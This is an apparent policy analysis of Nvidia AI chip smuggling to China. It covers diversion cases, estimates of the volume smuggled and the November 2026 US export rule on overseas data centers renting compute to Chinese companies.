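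Reuters reports that Nvidia's supporters argue it cannot keep track of every product after selling it. That is reasonable for a box of graphics cards but less persuasive for the largest buyer in a region, especially since Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed and counted the chips there.

### Other prosecutions

Most smuggling cases have been far smaller. By mid-November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments had counted 17 defendants across six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

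The first conviction came in Texas, where Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over a scheme involving $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes a US attorney as saying that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources" and that more than $50 million had come from sources tied to China. Here again, a seller who compared the order with the buyer's business would have had a reason to stop. Authorities seized some of the chips, but about 1,776 are believed to have reached China, according to the plea agreement that Epoch AI cites.

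Federal prosecutors in Florida charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips illegally. In March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*, prosecutors charged three more people with trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand. Later that year, police in California arrested a technology executive in connection with $300 million of servers, and Taiwan indicted nine people in a case involving Blackwell B300 chips.

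Singapore's own large case began in early 2025 with servers that suppliers had shipped through the city to Malaysia. A minister said at the time that he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Prosecutors have since charged five people and six companies. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the newest charges concern 917 servers bought from the company Aperia International in 41 transactions. Under Singapore's fraud laws, a false statement to a supplier may be a crime even if the export itself was legal there.

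Small shipments are also hard to follow. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or $268,000 each on average. At around $30,000 a chip, the average shipment held about nine chips, too few to notice in a national total.

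### Why a total would not have caught either case

Neither Megaspeed nor Company-1 faced a quota. Under a quota, officials would have counted the chips arriving in each country or at each company. In both cases, the chips arrived where the seller had declared. The alleged crime came afterward, when someone moved them, and moving them would not have changed the count.

A very low limit would have reduced the scale of the alleged diversion. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers had the computing power of about 141,000 H100s, nearly three times a middle-group country's basic allowance under the Diffusion Rule. Under such a limit, BIS would have refused most of those orders, but it would also have refused the same orders from an honest data center company.

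The $510 million that allegedly reached China in spring 2025 was about a fifth of the total value, or roughly

141,000 × 510 ÷ 2,500 ≈ 29,000 H100e.

If those servers contained only Blackwell chips, the figure would be closer to 40,000. Either way, the total would have fit within one country's allowance of about 50,000 H100s.

A company-wide limit based on need would have failed in a different way. To set one for Megaspeed, officials would have asked for its customer contracts, and Megaspeed could have shown them contracts with Alibaba. If half of the $13.3 billion in its records represented real demand for hardware, that would justify a limit of about 195,000 chips at $34,000 each. Megaspeed imported 136,000, so it could have stayed about 59,000 under the limit even if all 50,000 unexplained chips had gone to China.

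Requiring a license for each sale would have helped more than a quota on total sales. But a license application describes the buyer's plans, and Company-1's paperwork allegedly described a plan that nobody intended to carry out.

Doubts about Megaspeed arose from comparing the number of chips that had arrived with the number on site. Malaysia could make this comparison routinely, but to know how many chips should remain, it needs reliable records of both arrivals and lawful exports. Its export permits record the exports, but it did not require permits for arrivals. Malaysian investigators are now trying to reconstruct Speedmatrix's arrivals from customs declarations, and the case depends on whether those declarations were true.

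## Estimating how many chips were smuggled to China

The Megaspeed and Supermicro cases each came to light because someone looked closely at one company. Nobody looks that closely at every buyer, so researchers have to estimate the total number of chips smuggled to China from indictments, press investigations and advertisements.

The most detailed study, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. If the true figure were 1.6 million, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

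Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The diversion estimate starts from chips that left lawful supply chains outside China, and the resale estimate starts from the market for smuggled chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation for each estimate, which repeatedly draws every uncertain number at random from a plausible range and records the spread of results.

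### Adding up the alleged diversions

Epoch AI listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The 12 cases add up to about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000) account for 89% of the total.

Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI allows for this in two ways. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's unexplained chips. It also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate overall. Taking the middle of each range gives

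(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e,

where the 30,000 covers the ten smaller cases. Epoch AI's published median implies a figure closer to 130,000, probably because its model discounts the smaller cases too. Either way, the correction removes about half of the alleged computing power.

If none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, the figure of 153,000 would fall by 29%, to about 109,000. That is a large change for one disputed case, but the next step in the calculation matters more.

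### The share of smuggling that comes to light

To allow for smuggling that nobody has reported, Epoch AI divides the corrected allegations by the share of diversion that it thinks has been detected:

total smuggled = corrected allegations ÷ share detected.

The table applies this to 130,000 H100e.

| Share detected | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 |
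| 80% | 163,000 |

The same evidence supports a total of 163,000 or one eight times as large, depending on a number that nobody can observe.

Epoch AI gives two versions of its range for that number. The main text has 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote is probably the version behind the results. Epoch AI used a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, for the number of sellers in China. If it did the same here, the median should be the square root of the product of the two ends of the range:

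√(0.10 × 0.60) = 0.245

√(0.10 × 0.80) = 0.283.

Only the 60% limit gives 24.5%, so the 80% row in the table is probably outside the range that Epoch AI simulated. With a 60% limit, the median estimate for the diversion route is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The 25% figure comes from comparisons with other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can also reveal earlier shipments.

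Some cases stay hidden from the authorities. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, retell one that became public because a broker described it to reporters. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian shell company. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data center to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them, and sent them on to China some weeks later.

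Applying a single detection rate to every scheme is a crude correction. At 25%, three chips go undetected for every one detected. Since two cases dominate the list, the undetected chips would have to come from several more schemes of that size or from a very large number of small ones. Big schemes are easier to notice because they involve more staff, larger payments and data centers that should be using a lot of electricity. This suggests investigators have found more than 25% of the smuggled computing power, even if they have found fewer than 25% of the smugglers. However, the publicly known share could be lower, because some schemes from 2025 may still be under secret investigation.

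Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but its 90% interval starts at 290,000, which implies a more than 5% chance that the total is below 300,000. The estimate from the diversion route alone implies a larger chance.

### Counting the sellers in China

Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so dealers advertise them and reporters can find the dealers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 dealers and spoke to 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

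The resale route multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips each. The middle values, again on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips:

75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips.

Some companies arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which raises the total to

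120,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips.

The full simulation allows for a few very large sellers, which raises it further.

Sales per dealer are the least certain part of the estimate. If each of the 75 dealers sold 204 chips a year, the total before the last step would be about 15,000, and if each sold 12,000, it would be 900,000. Grunewald and Fist took the lower limit from the average in press reports and the upper limit from reports of larger regular orders. These reports may overstate sales, because reporters hear about them from people who want to look well supplied.

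Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings, which implies

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips.

They treat the listings as evidence that a market exists but not as a measure of its size, because some are probably fake and two brokers could advertise the same chips.

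For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range to between 20 and 200 dealers. It also raised the upper limit on sales per dealer for April to July, when the United States had blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips in those months, and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth. The median estimate for the resale route over both years is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

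### Combining the two results

Epoch AI averaged the simulated results of the two routes, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. A weighted average of the two medians would be at most 615,000, but the combined median is 660,000 because both sets of results include a few very high values. For example, if each route were equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1,000,000, each would have a median of 500,000, but the averages of the nine possible pairs would have a median of 650,000.

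Averaging also narrows the range, because a very high result from one route is usually paired with an ordinary result from the other. This is justified only if the two routes' errors are independent, but the routes share some evidence. Deals by three large brokers appear in both sets of cases, and the servers that the Financial Times saw on sale in 2025 may include some from the alleged Supermicro scheme.

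Epoch AI averaged the totals instead of adding them, so this overlap did not make it count those chips twice. But the overlap makes the totals' agreement less reassuring, and the interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million is probably too narrow.

### Earlier estimates

In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist's best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year. They thought a concerted effort could move thousands to tens of thousands a year. By June 2025, their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

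Their model gives a 75% chance that small dealers were the only major channel. It gives a 20% chance that cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia were also buying chips in bulk and sending many of them to China, as US authorities suspect Megaspeed of doing. The remaining 5% is the chance that the whole approach is wrong.

Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts the 140,000 chips from 2024 as 140,000 H100e and adds a median estimate of 312,000 for 2025, for a total of 452,000. The 2025 median was 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment, which raised it by 30%.

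ChinaTalk's range for the total, 193,500 to 1,345,000, comes from adding the low ends of the ranges for the two years and then the high ends. The total would be at either end only if both years were at that end, so this range is probably too wide.

The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the estimates, which differs slightly from the rounded figures above.

| Year | Source | Chips | H100e | 90% range (H100e) |
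|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips is 23% higher than the other two estimates combined, but its estimate of total computing power is 47% higher. The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers moved more H100s and fewer older A100s in 2024, and that about half of the chips in 2025 were Blackwells. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI relied on CNAS for much of its resale-based estimate.

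### Trade records from Malaysia and China

Customs data offer a check that does not depend on brokers or a detection rate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 comparison of Chinese and Malaysian records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $34,000 per chip, the price implied by Megaspeed's imports, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 94,000 chips.

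Smuggling could produce this pattern, since a smuggler has good reason to deceive Malaysian officials and much less reason to deceive Chinese ones. Several other things could contribute to it:

- Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made, and exports by where the seller sends them. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Singapore who resells it to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. Malaysia makes many servers. TrendForce (2025) cites a report that Supermicro's plant in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month.
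- Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures.
- The two countries may classify the same shipment differently. The codes are also broad. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that they cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops.
- Import values normally include freight and insurance, which export values leave out. This would explain only a small part of a sixfold difference.

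Malaysian customs has caught shipments that fit the smuggling explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that in October 2026 officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 servers declared as ordinary electronic goods and bound for another Asian country. Customs has linked the same network to seizures worth just over $25 million. These seizures amount to under 1% of the gap, although the gap covers earlier years.

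Analysts could look for AI servers in the data by value per kilogram, because these machines cost far more than ordinary ones of the same weight. This method works only if shippers report weights and values honestly. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes expensive chip shipments that C4ADS found with no recorded weight and suspiciously round values. The gap makes it more plausible that a smuggling route worth billions of dollars exists, but analysts would have to rule out the lawful explanations to establish that.

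### Newer figures and Nvidia's position

In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much higher estimate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, SemiAnalysis put the power demand of the restricted Nvidia hardware that had reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, and claimed that the Commerce Department had reached a similar conclusion. SemiAnalysis did not disclose the number of chips.

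Tom's Hardware divided 1.5 gigawatts by the power rating of each chip and got about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million Blackwell B200s. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, at 10 kilowatts for eight H200s and 14 for eight B200s, the total would be about 1.2 million H200s or 860,000 B200s. Even 1.2 million H200s would be nearly twice Epoch AI's median. The SemiAnalysis figure also appears to cover a later period, so the two estimates may differ partly because smuggling continued in 2026.

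Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* credits Epoch AI with an estimate of about two million smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. This looks like a mistake, because Epoch AI's April study gives a median of 466,000 and an upper limit of about 1.1 million.

Nvidia long denied that chip diversion was a problem. In 2025 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in Engadget's *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*, Huang told two House committees under oath on December 1, 2026, that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

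Huang still denies that Nvidia did anything wrong. In a written statement, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says he didn't know Alice Huang was a spy*, he maintained that the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips. His denial is compatible with his admission, because a server maker or distributor can sell chips to a smuggler without Nvidia's knowledge. The admission establishes that chips were diverted, but not how many.

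### Chips that Chinese companies rent

All of these smuggling estimates leave out chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. Epoch AI excludes them because renting was generally legal. ChinaTalk counted them separately, at about 1.03 million H100e, more than twice its smuggling estimate. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, lowers the estimated rented share of China's computing power from more than a third to about a fifth.

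Smuggling estimates rightly leave out rented chips, so they understate the computing power Chinese developers can use. Renting also makes it harder to infer smuggling from the models themselves. Fernholz reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs in the published weights of leading Chinese models that their developers had trained them on Blackwells. Those chips could have been in China illegally or in a rented data center in Malaysia.

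### Measuring smuggling with random inspections

A random sample of chips would avoid having to guess the detection rate. The 2023 CNAS paper proposed that BIS keep a registry of exported chips and their owners, pick chips at random and require the owners to produce them at short notice. If smugglers have taken N chips out of a stock of S, the number of inspections needed to find at least one missing chip with probability p is

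ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S).

With a stock of 1 million chips, 10,000 of them smuggled and p set at 90%, the answer is 229 inspections.

A larger sample could also estimate the total. Epoch AI's median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so its interval runs from roughly 1.3% to 7%. If BIS could sample 1,000 chips worldwide, chosen in proportion to their computing power, it would expect to find about 13 missing if the low estimate is right, 30 if the median is right and 70 if the high estimate is right. Chance would typically move those counts by four to eight chips, so the sample would narrow the range considerably.

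The method depends on knowing who should have each chip, and in 2023 BIS had no reliable record of that. Inspectors would also have to check serial numbers and look for tampering to catch replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case.

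## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers: checking who uses the chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generally rent them in Singapore or Malaysia and use them over the internet from an office in Shanghai. On November 19, BIS began requiring a license for AI chips bound for any data center outside the United States that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

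### How renting escaped the controls

Export controls were written for things that move from one country to another. When a customer rents a server, the server stays in place and the customer receives only the results of its calculations. BIS concluded in a January 2009 opinion that supplying computing power this way was not subject to its rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

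In October 2023 BIS required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. It did not say whether a data center that rented chips to such a company had bought them "for" that company. Data centers in neighboring countries grew quickly in the following years. According to National Law Review, their operators had little reason to smuggle chips into China if they could lawfully rent them to Chinese customers.

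The Commerce Department's first approach, proposed in January 2024, was to have American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, but not a Malaysian company renting out its own servers. When BIS corrected its chip rules that April, it again did not address cloud access, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*.

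Congress considered giving BIS explicit power over remote access. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in mid-January 2026. BIS had supported the bill, but it has not become law.

### The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries

In spring 2026 a dispute arose over whether Chinese companies could buy the chips through their foreign subsidiaries without a license. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the license requirement for these sales to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in 2025, some sellers wondered whether the requirement had lapsed too. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" reached officials in Washington on May 29.

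BIS answered two days later with guidance confirming that a seller needs a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located, and that this had been the rule since November 2023. But some Trump administration officials privately believed that the gap had been real and that companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

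The guidance covered buyers, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could not buy 1,000 Blackwells without a license but could still rent them from a Singaporean data center.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

BIS (2026) released the new rule in mid-November as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before public comment. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

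The rule concerns companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or one of more than 20 other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. These can be called covered companies. A seller needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, covered companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. In H100s, that is

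12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758,

so the 759th chip crosses the threshold. The next table gives the equivalent for other hardware. All its TPP figures come from National Law Review except the one for the H100 and H200, which is the figure used above.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
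| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Only the computing power that covered companies can use counts toward the total. A data center with 100,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese company stays below the threshold.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. About 95 servers with eight H100s each would reach it, drawing roughly one megawatt, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance had focused exporters' attention on data centers above ten megawatts. The threshold is also about 0.25% of the size of the leading cluster that BIS apparently expected for early 2026.

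However, TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week is over it, while one that rents 750 for three years is not. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100's 16-bit speed. That run would take about five months on 758 H100s. A customer below the threshold can therefore do serious AI work, though not train the largest models of 2026.

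It is less clear whether BIS adds covered customers together. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building. WilmerHale describes the total as the access received by companies within the rule's scope, so the two would together reach 1,000 chips and require a license. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group, which would leave both companies below the threshold, though combining their totals would be more cautious.

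The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer across several buildings. Linked data centers are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The link can be digital, so the sites may be in different cities.

### What a seller is presumed to know

The license requirement depends on the seller's "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Without further rules, a seller could protect itself by asking no questions. BIS therefore expects the seller to collect information about the data center's customer checks, including whether covered persons own or control any of the customers, directly or indirectly. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves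 the doubt before shipping.

The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that a license may be necessary when a customer from another country trains AI models for a covered company, takes part in such training or provides models to it. A Korean developer that rents 2,000 H100s and trains a model for a Chinese bank could therefore trigger the requirement, even if it has no Chinese owner and no Chinese user logs in to the chips. Providing models is a much broader category than training them to order, and read literally it could include a developer with one Chinese customer among thousands. BIS will have to clarify how much of that developer's computing power counts.

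BIS excluded computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as online stores and social media apps do. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and a system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. Katten found an inconsistency between the regulation, which exempts recommender systems, and BIS's introduction to it, which indicates that operators already serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a license.

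The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips are not exported. A Chinese company that loses access to 5,000 H100s in Johor could try to rent as many in Virginia instead. The 2024 proposal on customer identification addressed that route. The rule applies to American-owned data centers abroad, so an American cloud company's site in Tokyo has to meet the same conditions as a Japanese competitor's.

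### Chips already installed

Most of the chips that Chinese companies rent were in place before the rule existed. BIS applies the rule to them by treating a change to a forbidden use as a "transfer (in-country)", which already needed authorization in some cases. An operator in Germany with 10,000 chips needs BIS's permission to start renting 2,000 of them to a Chinese company, even though no chip moves. Whoever holds the chips must get this permission, including an operator that had no part in importing them.

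Operators that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant", though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the term to mean more than 12 million TPP. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that it is also unclear what happens to an operator that applies on time and is still waiting for an answer in February.

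BIS also announced that some chip rentals were already illegal. Under its interpretation, a chip is exported "for" a covered company if that company bought it, directly or indirectly, or uses more than 50% of the data center's computing power. The table applies both tests to data centers whose only covered customer is a Chinese company.

| H100s in the data center | Rented to the Chinese company | More than 12 million TPP? | More than 50%? |
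|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

The third row shows that a small data center can need a license even if it is below the new threshold. Which rule requires the license may also affect whether BIS grants it. BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case, but it presumes denial for direct sales to companies headquartered in restricted countries, except for the weaker chips it allows into China. BIS has not explained which policy it would apply to a customer that rents more than half of a data center.

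BIS advises companies to report themselves if they broke the older requirement. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and that seems right. The agency had advised for years that renting out computing power was not an export. A data center that relied on that advice now has to either report a violation it may not have committed or risk an investigation.

### Five countries and the United Arab Emirates

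A separate part of the rule requires sellers to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, no matter who will use them. BIS judged that all five countries have an elevated risk of diversion. It will review applications case by case and consider how well each country controls its exports and cooperates with American enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list.

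No license is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the seller must report these shipments monthly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

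In the Megaspeed case, BIS had no official record of lawful arrivals independent of Malaysian customs data. Together, the licenses and reports should provide one. Because transfers and re-exports also need a license or a report, BIS should know about lawful departures too. It would still have to count the chips on site to find any that are missing. Malaysia may help with this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), its trade minister announced in November that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

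The exemption assumes that American companies are less likely to divert chips. That is reasonable for a large cloud provider with a reputation to lose, but Hao Global, which pleaded guilty to smuggling, was a Texas company. A smuggler based in the United States could still buy chips for a Malaysian address without prior review, although its name would now appear in a monthly report.

The United Arab Emirates has had easier terms since BIS changed its rules in July 2026. Most shipments there need a license, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. Shipments need no license if the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved organizations. These terms do not override the data center control, so an approved operator in Abu Dhabi would still need a license to provide a Chinese company with 1,000 H100s.

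BIS also threatened to penalize governments that tolerate evasion. According to Mint, the penalties include restrictions on their exports to the United States and a lower standing in the American export control system.

### A customer check, step by step

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 1,000 H100s to Kitefin Cloud, an invented operator with linked data centers in Osaka and Fukuoka and 4,000 H100s already installed. Sales to Japan do not normally need a license, so whether this one does depends on Kitefin's customers. One customer, an invented Singapore company called Blue Orchid Analytics, rents 500 H100s in Osaka and 300 in Fukuoka. A careful check might go as follows.

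1. **Identify the customer.** Kitefin collects Blue Orchid's registration papers, its address, the names of its directors and the source of its payments. The company is two years old, and a firm in Hong Kong pays its bills. Neither fact proves anything, but both justify a closer look.
2. **Trace the owners.** Blue Orchid's only shareholder is another Singapore company. Kitefin asks who owns that one and learns that a software company in Shenzhen holds 60%. Blue Orchid therefore has a Chinese ultimate parent and is a covered company. If the Shenzhen firm held only 30% but could appoint most of the directors, Kitefin would still have to take it seriously, because the checks must cover control as well as ownership.
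3. **Ask about the use.** Kitefin gets a written statement of what Blue Orchid does with the chips, whether it trains models, and for whom. This would matter even if Singaporeans owned the company, because it might be training a model for a Chinese client or reselling its access.
4. **Add up the computing power.** The 500 chips in Osaka come to about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. But the sites are linked, so Kitefin must count all 800:

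   800 × 15,824 = 12,659,200 TPP.

It then adds the chips that other covered customers rent. Blue Orchid uses 20% of Kitefin's H100s, well under half. The total is over 12 million, so the server maker needs a license for the new chips, and Kitefin needs one to keep serving Blue Orchid after February 17. If Kitefin has no other covered customers, it could instead cut Blue Orchid to 750 chips. The exclusion for recommender systems would apply only if Blue Orchid used the chips for nothing else and the supplier filed its report. Katten recommends a contract that bans resale and restricted uses and lets the operator audit, suspend or terminate the service. Checks need to continue long after the sale, because Blue Orchid might change owners, take on a Chinese client or ask for more chips, and any of these could create a new need for authorization.

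The server maker asks Kitefin what checks it made and what it found, and keeps the answers in case BIS wants them. It does not have to interview Blue Orchid itself. If it ships without a license, it must also warn Kitefin that any later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission first. Both companies therefore have a reason to ask questions, but both also earn money if the deal goes ahead, the server maker from the sale and Kitefin from the rent.

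### Hidden owners and divided orders

A determined customer can lie about who owns it. If the Shenzhen company had put its shares in the name of a Singaporean friend, Kitefin's papers would have shown no Chinese owner. The presumption of knowledge works against a data center that refuses to answer, but the seller has a defense if the data center passes on a convincing false answer.

Operators can also check payments and login locations. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 800 H100s cost about $14 million a year, so an operator can trace where a two-year-old company with few clients gets that money. A customer can disguise the payments with an intermediary's bank account and the logins with a relay server, but every extra layer costs money and adds someone who might reveal the arrangement.

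In 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies, which would have helped with some networks of companies. It then suspended the change for a year, as its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) records. The suspension now runs until January 10, 2027, according to the regulatory tracker PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). The suspension makes little difference to AI chips when a listed company has a Chinese parent, because the headquarters test already covers its subsidiaries. It matters more for a company like Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore. BIS had to list six related companies by name, and would have to add any new ones the same way.

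A Chinese company could avoid the threshold without deceiving anyone by dividing its order among providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, it would have 7,000, and no operator would be over the threshold. Each operator would see only its own contract, much as each exporter in the narcotics system sees only its own shipment. The International Narcotics Control Board can add up those shipments, but nobody receives reports of rentals below 12 million TPP. Even a single operator might do something similar with sites that do not share workloads. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power that serves covered customers.

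This weakness is less serious for training than for other work. Training a large model requires chips that exchange data constantly over very fast connections, so ten clusters in ten cities are much less useful than one cluster of the same total size. They would be perfectly good for running finished models, generating training data or trying out many small experiments. Scale also limits the tactic. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate was that Chinese companies rented about 1.03 million H100e. Replacing that with rentals just under the threshold would take

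1,030,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 1,360

separate, unlinked sites. A few hundred such rentals would be much easier to arrange, and would still provide more than 150,000 H100e.

BIS could reduce the problem by asking operators to report covered customers at a lower threshold, say 100 H100s, without requiring a license at that level. It could then add up each customer's rentals across operators, if it could recognize the same customer under different names.

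### Costs for regulators and lawful users

BIS has taken on this work after losing nearly a fifth of its staff. It must now review every sale of advanced chips to non-American companies in five countries, along with applications from data centers around the world that want to keep their Chinese customers. BIS has not explained what would persuade it to approve a data center's application, so lawyers will tend to send everything that might help.

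The exemption for American recipients removes many of the largest buyers in those five countries from the queue, and the threshold removes small rentals everywhere. Private companies also do the first round of checking. But the monthly reports are useful only if someone at BIS reads them and compares them with other records, as DEA's experience with suspicious order reports shows.

Customers reasonably worry about confidentiality. A startup may not want a server maker to learn that it is renting 2,000 chips, especially if the server maker also supplies its rivals. An operator cannot limit its questions to Chinese customers, because it does not know which customers have Chinese owners until it asks. The exclusion for recommender systems is more intrusive, since an operator can hardly confirm that a customer uses its chips "exclusively" for one purpose without learning much about the customer's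 work.

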